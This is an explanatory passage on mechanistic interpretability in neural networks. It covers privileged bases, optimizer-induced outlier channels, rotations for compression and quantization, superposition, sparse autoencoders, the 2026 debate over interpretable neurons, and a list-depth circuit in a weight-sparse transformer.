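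Most normalization layers then multiply each channel by its own learned gain, and the result depends on whether this happens before or after the rotation. With gains of 2 and 1, applying the gains to (1, 0) and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41), but rotating first gives (1.41, 0.71). In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) solve this by multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix before rotating. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalization, also subtracts the average over all channels, and they move that step into the matrices that write to the stream. Neither change affects the network's output.

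### Why neurons have special axes and the residual stream does not

A rotation can't be undone in the same way inside an MLP layer because of the nonlinear function. Suppose the sums arriving at two ReLU neurons are 1 and −1. Their activations are (1, 0), and rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the sums first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change. The results differ, so the next weight matrix can't simply reverse the rotation.

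This applies to any nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that a function applied entry by entry commutes with all rotations only if it is linear. The theorem is about training algorithms, but the algebra is the same for a layer of neurons.

Researchers say that neurons have a privileged basis, meaning that the network's own operations single out a set of axes, one for each neuron. The residual stream has no privileged basis by construction, because layers only add to it and read weighted sums from it. This is unusual. Elhage and colleagues note that even ResNets, the most similar common design, apply nonlinear functions to their residual streams. Some hidden layers also lack a privileged basis. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists hidden layers that one can rotate freely because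 their nonlinear function depends only on the length of the whole vector.

Attention heads have arbitrary axes of their own. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token it can attend to, and the product of query and key determines how much the head takes from that token. Applying the same rotation to all of a head's queries and keys leaves every product unchanged. But in many recent models, the head turns queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, which rules out most of these rotations.

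### Favored axes in trained models

If nothing singles out the channels of the residual stream, a feature should point in a roughly random direction and spread over all of them. With 1,280 channels, its component in each would typically be about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its length. But the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers found that a few channels in large transformers have values up to 20 times as large as those in any other.

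Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated this in a model with 200 million weights. They counted the channels whose values rose above 6 or fell below −6 at least once in a batch of about 131,000 tokens, and found 20 to 60 out of 1,280 in a typical layer. They also measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few numbers are extreme. For 100 channels of which one is 1 and the rest are 0, it is about 98.

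A sum of features in random directions should have a kurtosis of 3. The model's activations had a much higher one, which fell almost exactly to 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activations. The extreme values therefore lined up with the channels. (A kurtosis of 3 would not have proved the opposite, since activations can look like a bell curve along special axes too.)

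They then looked for the cause:

- They replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike. The extreme values remained and may have grown slightly.
- They rotated the weights of the trained model. The loss, about 3.02 nats, barely changed, so the finished model did not need those axes, even with the rounding errors of floating-point arithmetic.
- They trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, but the extreme values now appeared along the axes in which the layers stored their weights, while the stream itself had a kurtosis of about 3.
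- They trained another model with a different rotation at every point where a layer read or wrote. The extreme values almost disappeared, and performance again stayed the same.

These results strongly suggest that training produces the favored axes and that the model can work without them. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, the standard optimizer (the algorithm that uses gradients to update the weights), but did not claim to have proved it.

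### How an optimizer can favor some axes

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been.

Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1, and the step size is 0.1. Ignoring the minus sign, gradient descent moves them by 0.3 and 0.1. Adam's first step moves both by 0.1, because it divides each gradient by its own size. Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, which turns the gradients into 1.41 and 2.83. Gradient descent moves by 0.14 and 0.28, which is the same step as before once it is rotated back. Adam again moves by 0.1 and 0.1, but rotating this back gives 0.14 and 0, so the choice of axes has changed the direction of its step.

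Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested the effect by training small GPT-2 models with different optimizers. The kurtosis of the residual stream was 140 with Adam and about 70 with RMSProp, both of which scale each weight's step separately. It was about 3 with plain gradient descent, but that comparison is weaker because those runs lasted eight times as long and, without momentum, predicted text much worse. A better test used their OrthoAdam optimizer, which does Adam's calculation in randomly rotated coordinates. It reduced the kurtosis to 3.0 and barely changed the perplexity, which was 26.8 instead of 26.6.

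Adam is not the only cause of high kurtosis. With OrthoAdam, the kurtosis went back up to 381 when the normalization layers had a separate gain for each channel. It rose to 323 when the attention heads used the ordinary softmax instead of a variant that lets a head give almost no weight to any token. At a larger scale, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens using Muon, an optimizer that works the same way in rotated coordinates. The excess kurtosis, which is the kurtosis minus 3, was 0.04, compared with about 1,819 in standard models. But they also changed the normalization layers and the embedding, so their result doesn't isolate the optimizer's effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found only small differences between models optimized with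 Adam and with Muon, and Adam's activations had slightly lower kurtosis on two of eight benchmarks.

Adam does seem to benefit from the usual coordinates. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights trained significantly worse under Adam after a rotation of all its weights. The rotated models of Elhage and colleagues trained normally, perhaps because they rotated only the residual stream, whereas the later experiment mixed weights from all over the network. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that rotations within each layer did less harm than rotations across the whole network, which fits this explanation.

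The choice of axes can affect which function the network learns. Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. Each pair started out computing the same function, but one of the two had randomly rotated queries and keys. Under gradient descent they stayed the same apart from rounding errors. Under Adam they differed after a single step, and by the end of training the matrices that combine queries and keys differed by 56%, even though rotation alone doesn't change those matrices.

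None of this gives the favored channels a meaning. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the channels with extreme values do not correspond to any feature, because the same ones stand out whatever the input.

*S2D* (2026) similarly argues that the main directions in the weight matrices carry meaning but that their extreme sizes are mostly a side effect of the optimizer. If an activation is large on every input, its large size can't distinguish one input from another, though small variations around its usual value still could.

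### Rotating real language models

Engineers use rotations to compress models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the residual stream so that its new axes line up with the directions in which activations vary most, then delete the axes with the least variation. The rotation leaves the output unchanged, so any loss comes from the deletion. They removed up to 25% of the weights from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, and the model kept 99% of its performance on tasks it had no specific training for.

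Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, rotate models to make rounding easier. They use Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign, so one extreme value spreads evenly over all the channels. With four channels, such a matrix can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). This halves the largest value, so the rounding steps can be half as wide. After rotation, a Llama 2 model ran with 4-bit weights and activations, and its perplexity rose by at most 0.47.

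Inside the MLP layers, the nonlinear function prevents the rotation from being built into the weights on both sides. The model has to compute the rotation each time it runs, just before the layer's last matrix, and only the reversal can be built into that matrix. *SmoothRot* (2025) also rescales individual channels, which shrinks activations of over 1,000 at this point to below 0.5.

These methods also qualify the earlier results on rounding. The number of bits a network needs per weight depends partly on the coordinates used to store it, because the same rounding can damage one version of a network much more than another that computes the same function.

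### What survives a change of coordinates

Some quantities stay the same under all three changes, and others under only some of them:

| Quantity | Swapping neurons | Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Rotating the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weight between a neuron and a residual channel | Same value, new position | Changes | Changes |
| The sign of that weight | Same | Same | Can change |
| The singular values of a weight matrix | Same | Can change | Same |
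| The direct effect of one neuron's activation on another's sum | Same | Changes | Same |
| The effect on the output of removing a whole neuron | Same | Same | Same |

Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. A matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values of 3 and 1. Rotating its output by 45 degrees changes its rows to (2.12, −0.71) and (2.12, 0.71), but the singular values are still 3 and 1.

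The direct effect of one neuron on another is an entry in the matrix product W_in W_out from above, and researchers call these entries virtual weights. They don't depend on the stream's axes because the product starts and ends at neurons. A product that ends in the stream does depend on them. For example, multiplying a head's query and key matrices removes the arbitrary axes inside the head, but the result still changes when the stream rotates. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply out the whole path from token to token.

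The effect of ablating a single weight, or setting it to zero, depends on the coordinates as well as the network. In the original two-channel example, ablating the later neuron's first weight cuts the connection completely, while ablating the second does nothing. After the rotation, ablating either weight halves the connection.

### Whether a value that could have been different can mean anything

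If a network could do exactly the same thing with a different value for a given weight, the original value seems to be an arbitrary result of the choice of coordinates. One might conclude that single weights have no meaning.

A weight's value can carry meaning even though it depends on the choice of coordinates. A temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and both numbers mean something to a person who knows the scale. A weight file likewise fixes one set of coordinates for all its weights. Changing one weight from 1 to 0.71 preserves the network's function only if many others change with it, so the weight's value is not arbitrary when the others are held fixed.

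The comparison with temperature is imperfect because Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same familiar property, whereas a residual channel on arbitrary axes may mix everything in the stream. A weight on that channel has a precise role, but the shortest description of that role may be a list of everything in the mixture.

The strength of the argument from non-uniqueness depends on what the weight connects. In a multilayer perceptron without a residual stream, a weight connects two neurons, or an input and a neuron. Swapping neurons only relabels them, and rescaling them is like changing units, so it makes sense to ask what such a weight does if the neurons themselves represent something. The argument is much stronger for transformers, because almost every stored weight has a residual channel at one end, and in the attention heads the other end is often arbitrary too.

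Training can remove some of this freedom. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, penalizes some scales more than others. The squared weights of neuron A, excluding the bias, add up to 4 + 9 + 16 = 29 before rescaling by 10 and about 1,300 after. Singh notes that rotation does not affect this penalty. In the two-channel example, the squares of the four weights add up to 2 both before and after rotation.

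A penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero, is different for these versions. The absolute values sum to 2 before the rotation and 2.83 after it, so training would favor the version in which each neuron uses a single channel. Residual channels in a network trained this way could be easier to interpret, because training would give their axes a special role.

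## Single neurons and patterns across many neurons

A layer's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what one neuron's activation represents, even though the same question about a residual channel may have no useful answer. Early studies found neurons that each seemed to represent one concept. Later studies found so many neurons responding to several concepts that most researchers stopped trying to interpret individual neurons. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had stopped too soon.

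### Neurons that seemed to stand for one concept

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in product reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favorable, although the training data contained no sentiment labels. When the researchers fixed this unit's value during text generation, the network produced favorable or unfavorable reviews depending on the value. This is stronger evidence than an ablation would have been, because the rest of the network responded to the value as if it stood for the reviewer's opinion.

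In 2021, Goh and colleagues described "multimodal neurons" in a network trained on images and captions. One neuron responded to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites this discovery among the early work that found neurons closely aligned with recognizable concepts. But a spider and Spider-Man are not quite the same concept, and researchers still disagree about how to count such cases. These neurons became famous because they were unusually clear, so they are poor evidence of how common clear neurons are.

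### Polysemantic neurons

Other neurons looked like arbitrary mixtures. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that when he and others first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer.

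Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project started by Cammarata and published the same year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found both single-concept neurons and signs of superposition in language models. They trained classifiers to detect a property of the text using only k neurons, and varied k. If one neuron detects the property nearly as well as a hundred, the property more or less has its own neuron. If accuracy keeps rising with k, the network has probably spread the property across many neurons.

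Paul Smolensky had already given a theoretical reason to expect mixed neurons. He argued in 1986 that the concepts a network computes with need not align with its individual neurons, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. For example, two neurons might carry the earlier mixtures of French and legal language, F + L and F − L. A later neuron can recover the amount of French or of legal language with two weights, so the network has full access to both concepts even though neither has its own neuron.

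This example has two features and two neurons, so the mixing isn't caused by a shortage of neurons. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses such cases to distinguish the observation that neurons are mixed from the most popular explanation for it. Neurons can also look mixed because the network represents a feature nonlinearly or builds representations that don't consist of separate features.

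### Five features in two dimensions

The popular explanation is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show how it works. One of them receives the strengths of five features, compresses them into two activations, and then tries to restore all five:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the five feature strengths, h contains the two activations, and x′ is the network's reconstruction of x. The matrix W has one column per feature. Each column holds two weights, which define an arrow in a plane. The network uses the same arrows to write the features into h and to read them out. In the training data, each feature is usually 0 and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′.

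When the features are active most of the time, the network keeps the two most important ones, gives them arrows at right angles, and drops the other three. But when all five are equally important and each is active only 5% of the time, it keeps all of them and points their arrows at the corners of a regular pentagon. With arrows of length 1, the columns of W are

(1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95).

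The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0.31 for neighboring arrows, which are 72 degrees apart, and −0.81 for all other pairs, which are 144 degrees apart.

Suppose that only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1. The two activations are then (1, 0), and reading them along the five arrows gives

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

The first number is right and the other four should be 0, so the squared errors add up to 1.5. ReLU turns the two negative numbers into 0, which cuts the error to 0.19. A bias of −0.31 removes the two remaining false readings but also lowers the correct one to 0.69, so the error is 0.10. Lengthening every arrow by about 20% and changing the bias to −0.45 brings the correct reading back to 1 and leaves almost no error.

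The drawback is that the bias also erases any feature with a strength below about 0.31. According to Elhage and colleagues, the trained networks end up with a slight negative bias and slightly longer arrows.

The trick can fail badly when several features are active together. These are the results with arrows of length 1 and a bias of −0.31:

| Active features, each at 1 | Readings along the five arrows | After the bias and ReLU |
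|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When features 1 and 2 are active, the network happens to reproduce both perfectly. When 1 and 3 are active, both are missing from the output, and feature 2 appears even though it is absent from the input. When all five are active, the arrows cancel and the network can't distinguish the input from an empty one.

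Superposition is therefore more worthwhile when features are rarely active together. If five features are each independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active together in only 2.3% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time. The benefit also depends on the nonlinear function, ReLU. Elhage and colleagues explain that without it, a network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions, because it cannot discard the false readings.

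Real networks have much more room than a plane. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a network can store a great many features with little interference between any two of them. (The overlaps also create unwanted connections between features, called interference weights.)

The experiment shows that superposition can happen and that ordinary training can find it. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the experimenters chose the features and how often each would occur. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalizes to real networks. The two activations in h are also more like channels of a residual stream than neurons, because no nonlinear function acts on them.

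### How a sparse autoencoder recovers features

If a network stores features in superposition, a reader needs to find the arrows without knowing the features in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposed doing this with a second network, a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations h from the network under study, rewrites them as a longer list f of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

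f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec f + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training in the original style minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …).

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the total strength of the features. The columns of W_dec must have a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink every f and lengthen the columns to compensate, making the penalty ineffective.

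The pentagon shows why this can work. When only feature 2 is active, h is (0.31, 0.95). An autoencoder whose directions lie along the two axes can rebuild h exactly with strengths of 0.31 and 0.95, which add up to 1.26. An autoencoder with a direction along the pentagon's second arrow can also rebuild h exactly, using one feature with a strength of 1. Its penalty is smaller, so training favors the arrow's direction.

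If λ is 0.1, the loss for this input is lowest at a strength of 0.95 instead of 1, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. Later designs use other functions and penalties, partly to avoid this shrinkage.

Autoencoders produced units that were much clearer than individual neurons. In the small model where the median neuron scored 0, Anthropic's researchers used an autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many with obvious descriptions.

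### Whether the recovered features belong to the network

A feature with an obvious description could still be an artifact of the autoencoder. For example, features 1 and 2 in the pentagon might nearly always occur together. Describing them separately takes a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2, but a single direction halfway between them can rebuild the same activations with a strength of 1.62. The penalty is lower for the single direction, so the autoencoder would learn one feature where the network has two.

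Similar problems occur in practice. Arora and colleagues list feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one feature into several narrower ones, and absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. An autoencoder also never rebuilds the activations exactly, and some of what it misses may affect the network's output. The overview *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) says that different teams found different features in the same model, and that a feature that seemed to represent God could also respond to text that was vaguely awe-inspiring or had no logical connection to religion.

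Researchers have also trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The usual summary scores were often not enough to show whether an autoencoder had found anything complex that the network had learned. One suggested explanation is that the text itself contains overlapping features, which even a random network largely preserves. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a network learned the feature in training.

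Some autoencoder features of trained models, however, clearly come from learned computation and are not artifacts. Changing them can change the model's output in the way their descriptions predict. The evidence supports treating each feature as a hypothesis about the network that needs its own causal test.

### How neurons compare with autoencoder features

Arora and colleagues compared neurons and autoencoder features in the language model Llama 3.1 8B by measuring how many of each a simple grammatical task requires. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and has to prefer "are" to "is". Some sentences have a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The sentences come in pairs, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs to find the important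 neurons or features and 40 to test them.

The measure was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. To find the important units, they estimated each unit's contribution as

(its activation on one sentence − its activation on the other) × the slope of the measure.

If a neuron's activation is 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and the slope is 0.2, its score is 0.4. The units with the highest scores form a circuit. Arora and colleagues then ran the original model with every candidate unit outside the circuit set to its average activation, and calculated

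faithfulness = (circuit only − everything ablated) / (intact model − everything ablated).

Suppose the measure is 5 for the intact model, 1 with all candidates ablated, and 4.6 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. The second score, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and leaves the other units intact. It should be close to 0, which would mean that the other units can't perform the task without the circuit.

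About 200 neurons, counted separately for each token position where they matter, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. The model has about 459,000 neurons. Neurons did as well as features from autoencoders that had eight features for each entry in the vectors they rebuilt.

Arora and colleagues made two changes that brought neuron circuits down to about the size of circuits built from autoencoder features. First, they used the activations just before the MLP layer's last matrix, where neurons have a privileged basis. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the layer's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they calculated the slope differently. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages slopes over several intermediate activations, and with it neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder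 features. That difference disappeared with RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the network at their values for the current input and calculates a single slope.

Earlier studies may therefore have underestimated neurons because of how they measured them. But the tie depends on the method, and the main test covers one grammatical skill in artificial sentences. That test also shows only that few neurons matter for the task, and they could be neurons that nobody can describe.

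A second experiment tested what some neurons do when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In the chat version of the same model, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores for this question. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if later layers used those neurons to represent Texas. Changing the "state" group never altered the model's top answer.

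One neuron's automatically generated description was the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Scaling its activation could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions tested. This is good evidence that a single neuron can have a specific role, but the selection favored clear examples because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for having descriptions that made sense.

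The six groups match groups that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate MLP layers. This agreement supports both approaches, because a quirk of one model or method would be unlikely to produce it.

### The argument over clean neurons

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in InceptionV1. He looked again at the pictures that activated the cat-and-car neuron and saw that they shared a V shape. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. People can find something in common between almost any two things, so the pool table is better evidence for the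 V shape than the cats and cars. Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

He also reinterpreted a circuit in which a car neuron seemed to feed several unrelated dog neurons. In 2019, he and Chris Olah thought the network was storing information about the car across the dog neurons for later layers to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination. If so, the dog neurons respond to some of the same things as the car neuron but do not jointly represent a car.

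His own explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron branches out from one meaning into related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The inputs it responds to by the end of training look unrelated unless one has seen the steps between them.

Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to the model's architecture. He retrained a version with modern improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes earlier work in which a different activation function also made neurons in language models easier to interpret. The share that people could quickly explain rose from 35% to 60%, though the change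 may have made other features harder to find.

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Like most recent language models, it has gated neurons. A gated neuron passes one weighted sum through a smooth nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts these two sides separately and calls them poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

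The commentary *I Can See Everything* cautions that the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a fair comparison, because the 1.7% came from an older model, GPT-2 XL, under a different criterion. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has also reexamined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and thinks that about 70% have one main meaning. Comparing this with the 1.7% is fairer because the model is the same. The sample gives a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points, so most of the uncertainty is about what counts as one meaning. Cammarata agrees that the share depends on this and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

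Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that partly understanding each neuron wouldn't guarantee a complete picture, since two neurons with harmless descriptions could do something harmful together.

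The meanings of a neuron for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" are arguably three, though they share one history, and both sides can describe the neuron accurately. It is more useful to ask whether a short description predicts what the neuron does on new text. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, tested this in another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They gave automatically written descriptions of neurons to a judge model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But this was a fairly easy test because the comparison passages were random text. The description "places in America" might pass it even for a neuron that responds specifically to Colorado.

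In a harder test, researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair. The descriptions therefore capture much of what the neurons do when they fire strongly, but miss a considerable part of it. Neurons also matter most when they fire strongly. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

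The choice of text may affect all these figures. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of studying networks is to predict their behavior in situations nobody has tried. A description that works on ordinary text could still miss what a neuron does on the strange inputs that matter most for this purpose.

### Looking at what a neuron writes

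Most of these studies start with the inputs that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead look at what the neuron adds to the residual stream in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on a question about a password-cracking program and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have almost nothing in common, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron pushes the model toward "John" both times. The automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

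Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This fits what one might expect, that a neuron's output is more consistent than its inputs, since a neuron always adds the same vector, scaled up or down and sometimes reversed. But a neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. The "John" neuron is arguably an example, because it seems to represent the name rather than any particular John.

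*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually do worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The classifiers may do better because the network spreads some of the relevant information over more neurons than a person would select by hand.

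Superposition could also occur elsewhere in the network even if every neuron stood for exactly one thing. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and they all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Unless most of the neurons duplicate each other's meanings, the stream has to hold more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles to one another.

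### What a single activation can represent

A single neuron's activation can carry meaning by itself. A reader who knows the activation of the neuron that responds to "is" in statements about capitals can predict fairly well how changing that activation would affect the answer. The prediction is least reliable when the activation is small, because the published descriptions mostly cover strong activations.

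An autoencoder feature also has a single activation, but the model doesn't store it. The autoencoder calculates it as a weighted sum of many of the model's activations, so the meaning belongs to a direction, and each of those activations contributes only a part. Even a perfect list of such features could explain what a whole layer does for a given text without explaining what a particular neuron in it does.

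Sometimes only a combination of neurons carries the meaning. In the Dallas example, a group of three neurons makes the model say "Austin". One of them helps produce the word without representing the city, and its automatic description is "words ending in 'un'".

The pentagon is a simpler case. Suppose that only one feature is active and the first of the two activations is 0.31. The active feature could be feature 2 or feature 5 at full strength, or feature 1 at about a third of its full strength. The second activation shows which one it is, since it would be 0.95 for feature 2, −0.95 for feature 5 and 0 for feature 1.

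## Graded and discrete meaning in the size of an activation

A label for a neuron usually describes when the neuron activates and leaves open what the size of the activation means. Suppose a neuron with the label "French" has an activation of 2 on one text and 4 on another. The difference could be read in several ways:

- Only on and off matter. Both texts contain French, and the difference is irrelevant.
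- The size is an intensity. The second text is more strongly French, like a novel compared with a menu.
- The size is a confidence. The network has better evidence that the second text is French and not, say, Catalan.
- The size is a quantity. The second text contains four French words and the first contains two.
- Different ranges stand for different concepts. An activation near 2 means French, and one near 4 means something else, such as legal language.

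Changing the activation from 2 to 4 by hand would help distinguish these readings. If only on and off matter, the rest of the network should behave as before. If the ranges stand for different concepts, the network should respond as if the text were about law.

### A residual channel that tracks list depth

One well-documented graded activation comes from a small transformer that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained on Python code while forcing nearly all of its weights to be zero. In Python, square brackets enclose a list, and a list can contain other lists. The model has to decide whether to close the brackets once, for a flat list, or twice, for a nested one. Gao and colleagues traced the decision through three steps:

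1. Each open bracket puts values into three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 adds these up into one number, which is high at open brackets and low elsewhere.
2. The head's queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so every token gets the same share of its attention. The head therefore averages this number over all the tokens so far and writes the average to residual channel 1249.
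3. A head in layer 4 uses channel 1249 in its query. If the value is high enough, this head writes a positive number to channel 1079, which makes the model output two closing brackets.

If the detector gives 1 at an open bracket and 0 everywhere else, the value in channel 1249 is proportional to

(open brackets so far) / (tokens so far).

This formula predicts mistakes:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average |
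|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray open bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |

The long nested list gets a lower value than the short flat one, so the model should close it with too few brackets. The stray bracket should make the model use too many. Gao and colleagues fooled the model with a stray bracket in a code comment. They also made the complete model, not just the extracted circuit, fail on long nested lists as the value of channel 1249 fell.

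This is much stronger evidence than a good match on ordinary lists, because the description of the circuit led researchers to errors that few people would have thought to look for. It also shows that the label "list depth" is only approximately right. The channel holds the density of open brackets, which tracks depth well when lists have similar lengths.

Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. They may also use an average, but other ways of tracking brackets could get worse with length too. Even if they do use an average, the shared mistake doesn't show that they keep it in a single channel.

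The three steps simplify the model slightly. Layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, apparently to amplify what layer 2 has written. Gao and colleagues found that deleting layer 3's contribution raised the loss by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's contribution raised the loss by 0.0007. They therefore left layer 3 out of the circuit and scaled up layer 2's contribution to compensate. They warn that careless rescaling of this kind can hide superposition.

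### When a threshold makes a graded value discrete

The head in layer 4 turns a graded value into something close to a yes or no. It does this with an attention sink, a learned score that competes with the tokens for attention but adds nothing to the output. If the head has one token to attend to, with a score of s, and the sink has a score of b, the softmax gives the token a share of

1 / (1 + e^(b − s)).

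Suppose that s is 100 times the value in channel 1249 and that b is 15. (These two numbers are invented for illustration.) The shares are then:

| Value in channel 1249 | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.005% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 0.14 | 14 | 27% |
| 0.16 | 16 | 73% |
| 0.20 | 20 | 99.3% |
| 0.25 | 25 | 99.995% |

This head's output is nearly the same for 0.05 and 0.10, and for 0.20 and 0.25, so depth is effectively discrete for later layers that read only that output. This holds only if ordinary inputs rarely fall near the threshold, where a difference of 0.02 changes the output a great deal. A ReLU neuron has only part of this effect, because it erases differences among negative sums but not among positive ones.

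A threshold also affects only later parts of the network on the same path. Channel 1249 keeps its graded value in the residual stream, where other layers can read it. The six channels in the circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only a few of them. The network may therefore use depth as a discrete value when choosing closing brackets but as a graded value for something else.

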